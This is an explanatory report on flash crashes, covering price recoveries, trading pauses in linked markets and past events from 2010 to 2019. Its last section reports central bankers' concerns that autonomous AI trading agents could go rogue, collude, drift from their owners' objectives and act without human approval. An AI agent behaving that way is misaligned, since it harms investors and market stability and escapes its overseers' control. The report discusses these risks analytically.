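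The Treasury market's reversal is good evidence that a large market can recover without a pause, but conditions were milder than in the E-mini in 2010. Treasury depth was still about a fifth of its usual level, while E-mini depth fell to less than 1% of that morning's level, and the spread in Treasury futures barely widened. A spike may also be easier to stop than a crash, because stopping it takes sellers, and people who already own bonds don't have to find cash to sell them.

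### The yen on 3 January 2019

Trading broke down much more severely in the currency market on 3 January 2019. At 9:36 a.m. in Sydney, the yen rose 3% against the US dollar in about 30 seconds, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019). The spread widened from about two hundredths of a yen to between one and three yen. Half a minute later the Australian dollar began to fall, losing 3% against the US dollar within about two minutes.

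Currency trading is spread over many platforms, and no single pause applies to all of them. CME Group, whose currency futures have pauses, wanted more platforms to adopt them, according to FX Markets' *CME calls for circuit breakers across FX platforms*.

The yen moved at one of the quietest times of the year. New York had closed, Tokyo had not opened, and many traders were still on holiday. Japanese banks, which often act as market makers in the yen, were closed for a public holiday. Many small investors in Japan had sold yen to hold currencies that paid more interest. As the yen rose, their brokers probably closed these positions automatically by buying yen, pushing it up further. Some market-making programs also switched off.

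Both currencies nevertheless recovered about half of the move within a few minutes, and more over the next hour. Traders who spoke to the Reserve Bank of Australia credited the Australian dollar's recovery to banks and institutions that had decided to buy. The market-making programs may have returned after these people's buying steadied the price.

This supports the view that returning buyers can end a crash even in an almost empty market. However, the central bank warned that its data were too incomplete to establish what had restored order. The recovery was also less complete than in Treasuries. Apple had warned of lower revenue shortly before, and the yen had already been rising gently as investors became more cautious, so part of the yen's later rise may have been justified.

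The recovery did little to help investors whose positions had already been closed. Golovtchenko (2019), in *Japanese Brokers Face $8.6m Loss Due to January Flash Crash*, reports significant losses among customers after the move triggered their stop-loss orders. A pause might have prevented some of these losses if enough sellers of yen had arrived before trading resumed.

### Events that last a second

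Two recoveries are too few to show how often prices recover. Much smaller events happen often enough to be counted, and *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports about a dozen a day in US shares. Most of these moves are far too small to reach a 5% price band, so trading usually continues without a pause.

In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded US shares in each of the years 2014 and 2021. They counted an event whenever a share's price moved by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds, over more than ten trades and without reversing direction. The definition comes from Nanex, the data company that disputed the official account of the 2010 crash.

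The number of events found rose from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021. Part of the increase came from American Airlines, which had 444 events on 28 January 2021 during a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet on a fall rush to buy shares back as the price rises. Without those events, the 2021 total is 1,017, still almost twice the 2014 total.

To measure what happened next, the researchers used a recovery ratio:

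recovery ratio = (E − P) / (E − S)

Here S is the price at the start of the event, E is the price at its end, and P is the price a given number of trades later. A ratio of zero means the price is still at its extreme, and a ratio of one means it has returned to where it started. For example, if a share falls from $50.00 to $49.50 in one second and later trades at $49.60, the ratio is (49.50 − 49.60) / (49.50 − 50.00), or 0.2.

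| Later price | Recovery ratio | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50.00 | 1 | Full recovery |
| $49.90 | 0.8 | Almost recovered |
| $49.60 | 0.2 | Hardly recovered |
| $49.50 | 0 | No recovery |
| $49.40 | −0.2 | Further fall |

In most events, the price stayed at or near its extreme at first. A few prices recovered after a single trade, and a few moved further in the same direction. More recovered over the following trades, but the proportions hardly changed between the 50th trade and the 100th. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that the first 50 to 100 trades determine whether a price will recover almost completely or only partly.

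An earlier study by the same research group, *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018), examined shares in the S&P 500 during 2007 and 2008. It allowed two seconds for each event instead of 1.5, because its data recorded times only to the nearest second, and found 5,529 events. About a quarter had almost recovered after one trade. Fewer than 40% recovered completely within 100 trades, and about 30% recovered less than a fifth of the price move.

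These figures make recovery look much less reliable than the famous flash events do, but 100 trades can pass very quickly. The E-mini's drop of 12.75 points in half a second on 6 May 2010 met the definition. If that drop ended at the low of 1,056, the recovery ratio was about 0.06 when trading resumed at 1,056.75. Trading was so heavy that the next 100 trades probably took about a second, while the price was still fluctuating near its low. This method would therefore have counted the drop as one that did not recover, although the E-mini later regained its whole fall.

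The studies show that prices often fail to recover at once, but not how many recover after a few minutes. They also can't distinguish overreactions from justified moves. Henrichs and colleagues argue that news is an unlikely cause because prices recover so fast. That argument doesn't apply to the many events in which prices did not recover fast, some of which may have been quick responses to real information.

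### Why some prices come back after one trade

US share trading is divided among exchanges, which may explain the fastest recoveries. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied 5,140 events in four volatile months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. They traced about 68% to intermarket sweep orders. A trader can use such an order to trade immediately on one exchange, even if another has a better price, but must also send orders to take the best quotes on the other exchanges.

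The weakness is that the rule protects only the best quote on each exchange and ignores the rest of the book. Suppose two exchanges have these bids for the same share:

| Bid price | Shares wanted on exchange A | Shares wanted on exchange B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50.00 | 200 | 200 |
| $49.98 | 0 | 1,000 |
| $49.70 | 300 | 0 |
| $49.40 | 500 | 0 |

A trader sends sweep orders to sell 1,000 shares on exchange A and 200 on exchange B. The order on A pushes the price down 1.2% to $49.40, although buyers on B would have taken 1,000 shares at $49.98. The next seller can get $49.98 from the buyers already on B, which gives a recovery ratio of 0.97 after one trade without any new buyers arriving.

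In a real case much like this, Goldman Sachs shares fell $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds on 7 October 2008 and immediately returned to their earlier level. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as sweep orders.

But not every such price recovers. BATS, a company that ran share exchanges, began selling its own shares to the public on 23 March 2012. According to Golub and colleagues, the price fell from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds as a series of sweep orders executed on Nasdaq. BATS withdrew the shares later that day, so this crash ended without a recovery.

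Sweep orders made up 87% of the trades in the events the researchers studied, compared with about 32% of share volume on 6 May 2010. The gap suggests that these orders contributed to the events, rather than just being common in all trading. However, about 28% of the events fitted neither of the two mechanisms the researchers looked for, and the researchers had deliberately chosen months with unusually many events.

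The other two studies also point to large orders arriving when the order book is thin. Braun and colleagues found that in 40% of crashes and 45% of upward spikes, a single market order moved the best quote far enough to meet the 0.8% condition. In 2008, Goldman Sachs shares had 124 events and Apple shares only nine, and Apple's order book had far fewer gaps between prices. In 2014 and 2021, spreads were already widening before the typical event began, and the largest jumps came with little trading. Henrichs and colleagues think that traders open gaps in the book by canceling orders, and that a market order then makes the price jump across them.

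They also conclude that high-frequency trading does not appear to be responsible, which goes too far because the public data they used don't identify traders. Anyone can send a large order into a thin order book, but high-frequency firms may have sent many of these orders or cancelled bids that would have absorbed them.

### A simulated market with no pause rule

*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market that no rule ever stops, which can show how prices might recover without a pause. In the model, 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones trade a single share. The slow traders act about every 20 minutes on average, and either follow the recent trend or buy when the price is below what the share is worth. Each fast trader waits until the price has moved by more than a set amount, then buys or sells at random, close to the best price in the order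 book.

Crashes start when only a few fast traders are active and most of them happen to be selling. The chance that at least three-quarters of them are sellers is about 31% when four are active, but only about 0.1% when 40 are. Spreads also have to be wide, so that the sales push the price a long way.

The crash then helps prices recover, because a large fall exceeds the set amount for many more fast traders. This activates them, and their purchases and sales roughly balance. Spreads narrow and the price goes back up. Without the fast traders, the model produced no flash crashes.

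The researchers also varied how long the fast traders left unfilled orders in the book. Each simulated trading session represents one minute, and each run lasts 1,200 sessions. The last column is the number of crashes multiplied by their average length.

| Minutes before fast traders cancel | Crashes per run | Average length in minutes | Total minutes of crash per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.1 | 124 |
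| 5 | 3.1 | 17.4 | 54 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20.1 | 43 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 19.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 24.0 | 24 |

Fast cancellation caused more crashes but shortened them. Traders who cancel quickly can compete more aggressively for slow traders' orders, which widens spreads and makes a crash more likely. But after a crash, quick cancellation removes orders at crash prices that would otherwise keep trades near the low. On balance the market was worse off, since it spent about five times as long in crashes with the fastest cancellation as with the slowest.

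These results depend partly on how the researchers defined a flash crash, which was a fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. When fast traders cancelled slowly, the average crash lasted 24 minutes, so some other falls may have taken longer than 30 minutes to recover and not been counted, which would make slow cancellation look safer than it was. The model also makes recovery easier than in a real market, because many of its slow traders know what the share is worth and buy when it is cheap.

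### Selection by outcome

The same problem affects the list of famous flash events. Suppose 100 markets fall 5% within minutes for no obvious reason, and 70 of them recover within the hour. People will probably call those 70 flash crashes and the other 30 crashes or bad days. Anyone who studies only the flash crashes will find that every price recovered, even though only 70% did. The recoveries of 2014 and 2019 therefore show that prices can recover without a pause, but not that they usually do.

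A fairer method picks events by the initial move, before looking at what came next. Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020) did this in *The drift burst hypothesis* for futures on the S&P 500, ten-year Treasuries, the euro, gold, oil and corn. They looked for short periods in which a price moved in one direction much more steadily than its usual ups and downs could explain.

The test compares the trend in a price with its volatility. Suppose a price moves one point up or down at random 16 times. The typical net move is four points, the square root of 16. If all 16 steps go down, the net move is 16 points, or four times the typical one. The actual test is more elaborate because it has to estimate both the trend and the volatility from noisy prices, but it also checks whether the trend is unusually large relative to the volatility.

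With a threshold of 4.5, the researchers found 2,101 such bursts over several years. Most moved the price by between 0.25% and 2%, so probably few of them triggered a pause. In about 71% of cases the price moved in the opposite direction over the next five minutes, and in the rest it kept moving in the same direction or didn't change.

A reversal rate of 71% is only about 20 percentage points above chance, since a price that moved at random after a burst would reverse about half the time. The true rate may be slightly lower, because the researchers dated each burst to the moment their measure peaked, and that peak is more likely to come just before a price turns.

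Most of the reversals were also small. The table shows averages for the E-mini, using a threshold of four and at most one burst a day. The last column is the reversal divided by the initial move, so it corresponds to the recovery ratio used for single shares.

| Type of burst | Move during five minutes | Move in the next five minutes | Portion recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All falls | −0.37% | +0.08% | 21% |
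| Falls with high volume | −0.55% | +0.13% | 24% |
| Falls with low volume | −0.27% | +0.05% | 18% |
| All rises | +0.36% | −0.05% | 15% |
| Rises with high volume | +0.47% | −0.09% | 18% |
| Rises with low volume | +0.31% | −0.04% | 13% |

Prices reversed more after falls than after rises, especially when volume was high, as Huang and Wang's model of missing buyers predicts. A fall on light volume is more likely to reflect a change in what traders think the index is worth, so it is less likely to reverse.

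Some price falls are correct, so a price that stays down is not always a failure. Traders can also be right to reverse a move for reasons unrelated to a shortage of buyers. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The E-mini, the euro and oil fell sharply and soon recovered. Christensen and colleagues include this among their bursts, but the obvious explanation for the recovery is that the report was false.

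The evidence also has a gap for very large falls. Exchanges are most likely to pause trading when a price has moved a long way, so most events without a pause are small or happen in markets without a pause rule. The comparison of Nasdaq shares with and without pauses doesn't fill this gap, because it also included few crashes as severe as the one in 2010.

It is fairly likely that buyers would eventually have reversed the E-mini's fall on 6 May 2010 without a pause. The fall had the heavy volume that tends to come before stronger reversals, and the yen later recovered from a market with similarly few orders. None of these studies shows how much further the E-mini would have fallen first, or how many more investors would have sold on the way down.

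## Whether a pause in one market protects the markets linked to it

The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 stopped trading in the E-mini, but trading continued in the funds and shares tied to the same companies. Most pauses likewise stop one contract or share and leave the markets linked to it open. A pause helps those markets if it keeps a fall from spreading, but it hurts them if sellers move there or if buyers there needed the paused market to hedge.

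### What a link carries

Cross-market arbitrage spreads a fall, but it also makes the fall smaller where it began. Suppose two markets trade the same asset. Selling 1,000 units lowers the price by 1% in the first market, while the second can absorb 4,000 units for the same 1%. If someone sells 10,000 units in the first market and nobody does any arbitrage, the price there falls 10% and the second market doesn't move. With arbitrage, many of the units reach buyers in the second market, and both prices fall by the same percentage:

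fall = Q / (A + B)

Q is the number of units sold, and A and B are the numbers of units the two markets absorb for each 1%. The result is 10,000 / (1,000 + 4,000), or 2%.

*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes how arbitrage connects a seller to buyers in other markets. Without arbitrage, the seller has only the local buyers.

A pause in either market cuts the link. The table shows what happens in the example while the pause lasts.

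| Paused market | What the sellers do | Fall in the first market | Fall in the second market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Sell in the first | 2% | 2% |
| Second | Sell in the first | 10% | None |
| First | Wait | None | None |
| First | Move to the second | None | 2.5% |

Pausing the market where the selling began protects the linked market if the sellers wait for trading to resume. They may still sell then, so the delay helps only if new buyers arrive in the meantime. Pausing the linked market instead removes four fifths of the buying capacity and makes prices in the first market fall five times as far.

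*Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery* (2019) examined the link between E-mini futures and funds that track the S&P 500. Buying and selling in the two markets moved together, but only briefly. The flow between them affected prices and liquidity most when markets were volatile, so a pause during a crash cuts the link when its effect is largest.

### A fund whose shares have stopped trading

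An exchange-traded fund also depends on the shares it holds because market makers use their prices to work out what the fund is worth. Suppose each unit of a fund holds one share in each of four companies. All four shares closed at $25 yesterday, so a unit was worth $100. This morning, the shares still trading cost $24 each. The others are paused, and traders think these could reopen anywhere between $20 and $25.

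| Shares paused | Value of a unit at the latest prices | Lowest value traders consider likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $96 | $96 |
| 1 | $97 | $92 |
| 2 | $98 | $88 |
| 3 | $99 | $84 |
| 4 | $100 | $80 |

As trading pauses in more shares, the calculated value rises because it relies more on yesterday's prices, while the price a cautious market maker would pay falls.

The arbitrage programs in the simulated market of Lee and colleagues bought an index and sold its shares when

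(1 + a) × price of the index ≤ total price of its shares

where a allows for costs and delays. In a calm market, a might be 0.1%. With two shares paused, a market maker who will pay only $88 for a unit with a calculated value of $98 is in effect using an a of about 11%.

The market maker can't hedge properly either, since it can sell only the shares that are still trading. If it sells twice as many of those to make up for the others, it pushes them towards their own price bands and may cause more pauses. The simulated programs could also make a fall worse. When they couldn't complete every part of an arbitrage trade within a set time, they reversed the parts they had completed, so a program that had bought the index would sell it again, adding to the selling it had just absorbed.

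### The slow-downs of 2010

In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard for single shares, called liquidity replenishment points. If a share's price moved too far too quickly, the exchange paused automatic trading in it so that market makers on its trading floor could add bids. Other exchanges had no such rule and kept trading the share.

*The Trade* reported a widespread view that the NYSE had sped up the selling by slowing its trading when other exchanges did not. On this view, the slow-downs made the NYSE's bids harder to reach while sell orders kept arriving elsewhere, as in the last row of the first table. Mary Schapiro, the SEC chair, said that differing rules across exchanges had worsened the disruption, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

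Procter & Gamble and Accenture kept falling after the NYSE slowed trading in them, so the slowdown could have contributed to their falls. But 3M had reached its low before the slowdown, so its fall must have had another cause.

Even the first two cases don't show that sellers changed exchanges. The rule applied only to shares that were already moving sharply, which might have kept falling anyway. CFTC and SEC staff noted that slow-downs had become much more frequent from about 1 p.m., well before any share traded at a cent. Market makers' own stops and the internalizers' extra orders could also have depleted the order books without any slow-down.

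The NYSE also had no trades to cancel that evening, so sellers who waited there avoided the worst prices. The slow-downs probably did some harm in shares like Accenture, but mainly because sellers who moved to other exchanges found so few bids there.

Before 2:40 p.m., the link between some US stock exchanges had also weakened. An exchange normally has to pass an order on if another exchange has a better price. It can suspend this duty towards an exchange that responds too slowly, which the rules call "self-help". Nasdaq and BATS used self-help against NYSE Arca after it repeatedly failed to answer orders within a second. A seller on Nasdaq might then miss a bid of $39.50 on NYSE Arca and sell at a much lower price.

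Almost all exchange-traded funds had their main listing on NYSE Arca, so CFTC and SEC staff suspected in May 2010 that the loss of access to that exchange had hurt funds most, as quoted in Misunderstood Finance's *CFTC/SEC Release Preliminary Findings on May 6 Unusual Market Events* (2010). This might help explain why funds did so much worse than shares. But brokers could still send orders to NYSE Arca themselves, and thousands of the cancelled trades had taken place there. The exchange had run out of bids in many securities, so better access would not always have helped sellers find a buyer.

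### The gap between the E-mini and SPY

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen use very frequent price data to argue that a failure of arbitrage may have helped cause the crash itself. Prices for the same thing normally stay close together across exchanges, but they began to drift apart seconds before the crash. Menkveld reports this for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares that crashed hardest. In 3M, for example, quotes on BATS moved away from those on other exchanges just before the price plunged. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices separated first were the first to crash.

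When the gap was widest, traders were offering E-mini contracts for over 1% less than others were bidding for SPY. An arbitrage firm could have made about $530 per contract, before costs, by buying E-minis and selling SPY. A gap that large suggests that many of these firms had stopped trading or no longer trusted the prices.

Waddell & Reed sold most of its 75,000 contracts after the link to other markets had broken, when it could reach few buyers outside the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value.

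The CME's pause probably did not cause the break in the link between futures and shares. Lee and colleagues point out that the pause must have cut that link for five seconds. But Aldrich and colleagues note that Menkveld and Yueshen found large gaps between the two markets both before and after the pause.

SPY doesn't seem to have suffered from the pause in E-mini trading, although it was vulnerable. When the pause began, buyers wanted only about 600,000 SPY shares, worth about as much as 1,200 E-mini contracts. Sellers who switched from futures to SPY could have used up those bids within seconds. Instead, SPY began to rise shortly after the E-mini did. Waddell & Reed's program was set up to sell only futures, so the largest known seller had to wait. This is the best case for the view that a pause can protect a linked market, but the result depended on pausing the market where the selling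 was.

Labels on delayed price reports for SPY may also have contributed to the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that the data feed began marking these trades as late when the delay reached 90 seconds, and that prices started to recover immediately afterward. The labels could have helped trading programs tell old prices from current ones and start trading again. The researchers call this explanation tentative. The pause came at almost the same time and may have been necessary for the data to improve.

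Menkveld suggests using price gaps as a warning. A program would learn how much prices normally differ between exchanges and raise an alarm when the difference became abnormally large. This could detect a broken link whatever the cause, but false alarms would be a problem. Such systems commonly set the limit at three standard deviations above the average. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 0.135% of readings would exceed that limit by chance. One reading per second over a 6.5-hour trading day would then produce about 32 false alarms for each share. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms but might miss real crashes or detect them too late.

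The gaps may also have been an early symptom of firms leaving the market, with no separate effect on prices. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right for a study of one crash.

### Funds without reliable values on 24 August 2015

Pauses did more visible harm on the morning of 24 August 2015, when futures, shares and funds stopped and resumed trading at different times. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* includes part of an SEC research note describing that morning.

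Before the share market opened, the E-mini fell 5%, its limit at that hour, and trading in it paused from 9:25 to 9:30. Market makers in shares and funds therefore lost a common hedge just before the opening. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca opened electronically at 9:30, but the NYSE still opened shares partly by hand on volatile days. It had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. Other exchanges were already trading these shares, but their prices were less reliable without the NYSE's opening auction.

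Market makers in many funds therefore faced much the same problem as in the four-share example. Depth near the best prices in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds, was more than 90% below normal in the opening minutes. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. The other 220 were mainly in company shares.

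Many funds paused repeatedly because the reopening auctions attracted too few buyers. Eric Noll, head of the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC committee that market makers had often stayed out of these auctions, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. Another speaker, quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, said a five-minute pause was sometimes too short for the underlying markets to settle.

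The price bands also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund is worth $95 but reopens at $70, with a band of 10% on either side. Nobody can pay more than $77, so trading soon pauses again. If every auction reopens the fund at the top of its last band, it pauses at $77, $84.70 and $93.17 on the way back. These three pauses take at least 15 minutes in total, and anyone who sells between them gets less than the fund is worth.

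Late openings also kept the market-wide pause from triggering. The published S&P 500 index used each company's latest price on its main exchange, which was Friday's closing price for stocks that had not yet opened on the NYSE. The published index fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% trigger, while SPY fell 7.8% and the current value of the shares it held fell 8%.

A market-wide pause might not have been better for everyone. SPY reached its low by 9:35 and was above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute pause would have kept buyers out during the rebound. But it would have stopped trading in funds and the stocks they hold at the same time, giving the NYSE time to open trading in more stocks before the funds traded again.

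The missing NYSE prices can't explain all of the trouble in exchange-traded funds. QQQ, a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, holds no NYSE-listed shares, and Nasdaq opened all its stocks on time. Yet Nadig notes that QQQ traded at as large a discount to the value of its holdings as IVV, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. SPY also tracks the S&P 500, but its price fell by nearly the same amount as the value of its holdings. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

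Heavy selling into nearly empty order books probably explains more of the damage. Unreliable share prices were one reason the books held so few orders, and the pauses then made it harder for buyers to correct the worst prices.

### What changed after August 2015

Regulators dealt with the late openings first. In July 2016 the SEC allowed the NYSE to open shares on very volatile days without first publishing the usual price information, according to Reuters' *SEC Approves NYSE's New Market Volatility Rules* (2016). The SEC also changed the price bands so that, when a share does not trade in its opening auction, they start from the previous day's closing price, which should prevent some unnecessary pauses.

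Until 2017, other exchanges could restart trading in a paused share after ten minutes, even if its main exchange had not reopened it. Under an amendment described in Federal Register (2017), the pause continues until the main exchange has held its reopening auction. According to the SEC, no exchange or other trading venue may then resume trading without price bands.

According to Markets Media, the change brings orders together on one exchange. If buyers want 10,000 shares on one exchange and sellers offer 10,000 on another, reopening the exchanges separately may make the price jump on the first and plunge on the second. In a single auction, these buyers and sellers can trade with each other.

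This works only if the auction sets a sensible price, and Berkshire Hathaway's auction in June 2024 did not. The amendment also doesn't require trading in a fund to pause when many of the shares it holds are paused, so market makers may still have to price the fund from old share prices.

### Futures and spot sterling on 7 October 2016

In the sterling event, the pauses applied to futures while the currency itself kept trading in the spot market. The table combines timings from BIS and from Noss and colleagues. The spot prices come from a Thomson Reuters trading platform.

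| London time | Sterling futures on the CME | Spot sterling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Trading continues | Falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494 |
| 00:07:15 | Ten-second pause begins | Reaches $1.24, and spreads widen sharply |
| 00:07:29 | Price reaches its lower limit of $1.2217 | Still falling |
| 00:07:34 | No trades allowed below the limit | Reaches $1.20, and bids run out on several platforms |
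| 00:07:41 | No trades allowed below the limit | Falls to a low of $1.1491 |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | No trades allowed below the limit | Trades between $1.20 and $1.22 |
| 00:09:29 | Two-minute pause begins | Order book begins to refill at about this time |
| 00:11:29 | Trading resumes with a lower limit | Order book still thin |
| 00:11:57 | Another ten-second pause begins | Order book still thin |
| About 00:20 | Price settles | Settles about 2.2% below its starting level |

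Some banks and other market makers had programs that used CME futures to check their prices for spot sterling and to hedge. Suppose such a program buys £1 million from a customer. It can normally sell futures of the same value at once and wait for another customer to buy the pounds. When futures trading pauses, the program bears the risk of a further fall and has one fewer price to check its own against.

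Many programs widen their spreads or stop quoting when this happens. Some also watch competitors' quotes, so each firm that leaves can cause the next to leave. Firms told BIS staff they had stopped for between two and 30 minutes, and many of them needed a person to approve the restart.

The price limit on futures could also keep arbitrageurs away. At the low, spot sterling cost $1.15, about 6% less than the lowest permitted futures price of $1.2217. Normally an arbitrageur would buy the cheaper pounds and sell futures against them, which supports the spot price. But few traders would buy futures at $1.2217 when they could buy pounds for so much less, so the arbitrageur had almost nobody to sell to. The limit protected holders of futures from selling at the worst prices, but it may have deprived the spot market of buyers.

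The timing gives this explanation some support. Noss and colleagues estimated from past trading that the observed sell orders should have pushed the price down by 1.03% to 2.87%. The initial fall of 1.8%, up to 00:07:15, was within that range, but the full fall of about 9% was far outside it. Bids almost disappeared at about 00:07:17, two seconds after the futures pause began.

But sterling had also just dropped sharply, which was reason enough for many trading programs to stop. At nearly the same moment, banks that had sold currency options needed to sell more pounds as the price fell, and this pressure was greatest as sterling passed $1.24. BIS staff estimated that options hedging and customers' orders could have produced up to about £3.5 billion of sales. Trading on the CME and the Thomson Reuters platform totalled only a little over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the event.

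BIS staff concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the earlier price fall. Later data in the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) confirmed that dealers who left the market had made the fall worse, but they could have left because of the pause, the price fall or both.

The recovery suggests that the spot market could function without futures trading. Sterling rose from $1.1491 to at least $1.20 within about 20 seconds, while futures were still at their price limit. The spot order book began to refill around when the two-minute pause started. The futures pauses therefore probably deepened the fall somewhat, but they were not the main cause and did not prevent a recovery.

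### What coordination requires

According to BIS staff, pauses on only some exchanges or in only some parts of the market may have made matters worse in the events of both August 2015 and October 2016. Pausing linked markets together avoids this, but requires three things.

Linked markets need a shared trigger for pauses, so that no market maker is left trading a fund or currency without its usual hedge. They also need a coordinated reopening, so that buyers and sellers can establish reliable prices again before funds and futures resume trading. Someone needs authority over every venue, because an exchange that stays open while its rivals pause can take their business.

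| Market in 2026 | Shared trigger | Common reopening | Authority over every venue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US shares and funds | Yes | Yes, for each share or fund | Yes, the SEC |
| US shares and share-index futures together | Only for very large falls | Only after market-wide pauses | Divided between the SEC and the CFTC |
| Spot currencies | No | No | No |
| Crypto | No | No | No |

Trading pauses are most closely coordinated in US shares. The SEC explains that the price bands for each US-listed share, and the pauses they trigger, apply across the whole market. Sellers can therefore no longer avoid a pause by moving to another exchange, as they could in 2010.

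Share and futures exchanges also have procedures for stopping together after a very large fall, according to Nikolova (2018), in *SEC approves NYSE proposal to require certain members to take part*. The NYSE requires some members to join industry-wide tests of these procedures. The procedures cover market-wide pauses, such as the four in March 2020, but shares and funds keep trading during a brief pause in the E-mini alone.

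Currency markets have no common record of trades. After the sterling event, dealers could not agree on the lowest price, even though some contracts depended on it. Some dealers feared that discussing it would break competition rules. A shared trigger for pauses would need a price that all platforms accepted. Regulators in many countries would also have to impose the trigger, since much currency trading takes place directly between banks and their customers.

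Crypto exchanges have no common pause, and prices can differ widely between them even when none of them has paused, as the price of USDe did in October 2025. If one large exchange paused alone, sellers could move to the others, where falling prices would trigger more forced liquidations.

A wider pause also leaves investors with fewer ways to hedge or raise cash, and a false trigger stops more of the market. The E-mini pause of 2010 avoided most of these problems because it lasted only five seconds and stopped the market where the largest sale was taking place. A longer pause would have given sellers more time to move to SPY, whose order book was already thin.

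## Whether AI trading agents would buy in a crash or sell together

Most of the programs that traded on 6 May 2010 followed rules that people had written, such as selling 9% of the previous minute's volume. An AI trading agent uses a learned model to choose and place trades with little human supervision. It can read the news, estimate what a share is worth and respond to a situation nobody planned for. If prices fell without any news to explain it, such agents might recognise a bargain and buy within seconds, which slower investors could not do in 2010. But they might also draw the same wrong conclusion from the falling prices and all sell at once.

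### How far agents trade today

Few financial firms let AI agents act freely. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results of research that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. Some 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still made, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. About 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given an agent broad autonomy. These figures cover agents in general, so probably fewer firms let one trade.

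The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, concluded in November that firms still made only limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, expects this to change. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly".

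In November 2026, traders told Risk.net that AI agents that could replace them were a long way off (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). They cited the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships.

AI agents could take over much of the trading in the electronic markets where flash events happen, while human traders keep the work that depends on relationships. Relationships matter when a fund asks a dealer to find a buyer for a large block of bonds, but a fund doesn't need them to place an order on an electronic exchange.

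Private investors may be adopting AI faster than firms. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. Many of them presumably still place their own orders, but if a chatbot advises a million worried savers to sell, the effect on prices could be much the same as if AI agents had placed the orders.

### What earlier programs did when many shares fell

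The closest historical evidence comes from high-frequency traders. The 2018 study *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, by Jonathan Brogaard and co-authors, found that these traders on average supplied liquidity when one share moved sharply, buying as its price fell and selling as it rose. But they took more liquidity than they supplied when several shares moved sharply at the same time.

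Suppose a firm typically gains or loses $10,000 when it trades against a sharp price move in one share. If it does this in 25 shares that move for unrelated reasons, many of the gains and losses cancel out, and the typical total is only five times as large, or $50,000. If all 25 fall for the same reason, the losses add up to $250,000. A firm with a $100,000 loss limit can buy in the first case but has to stop in the second.

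This matches what happened on 6 May 2010, when high-frequency firms were net sellers of shares while the broad market fell. An AI agent may understand a crash much better than those firms' programs did, but if its owner gives it a similar loss limit, it will be constrained in the same way.

### Why central bankers are worried

Breeden worries mainly that trading agents may respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers, which would amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. She thinks the danger is greater if an agent's objectives drift from what its owner or the public wanted. She also considers it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. A firm could therefore discover a mistake only after its agent had traded on it many times.

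In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In a speech on 11 November 2026, which the Bank lists as *Principals and Agents*, he warned more specifically that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

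In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall had already distinguished AI traders that trade on what an asset is worth from those that trade on the flow of orders. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* quotes his fear that the first kind could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated", while the second could learn to amplify shocks.

Traders who know what a share is worth could make its price less stable if their estimates are all the same. Suppose 100 people value a share at anything from $80 to $120. If the price falls to $95, many of them will want to buy, and some still will at that price even if bad news lowers every estimate by $15. Now suppose 100 agents all value the share at $100. They keep the price very close to $100 on most days, but if the same news lowers all their estimates to $85, none of them will bid $95 or even $90.

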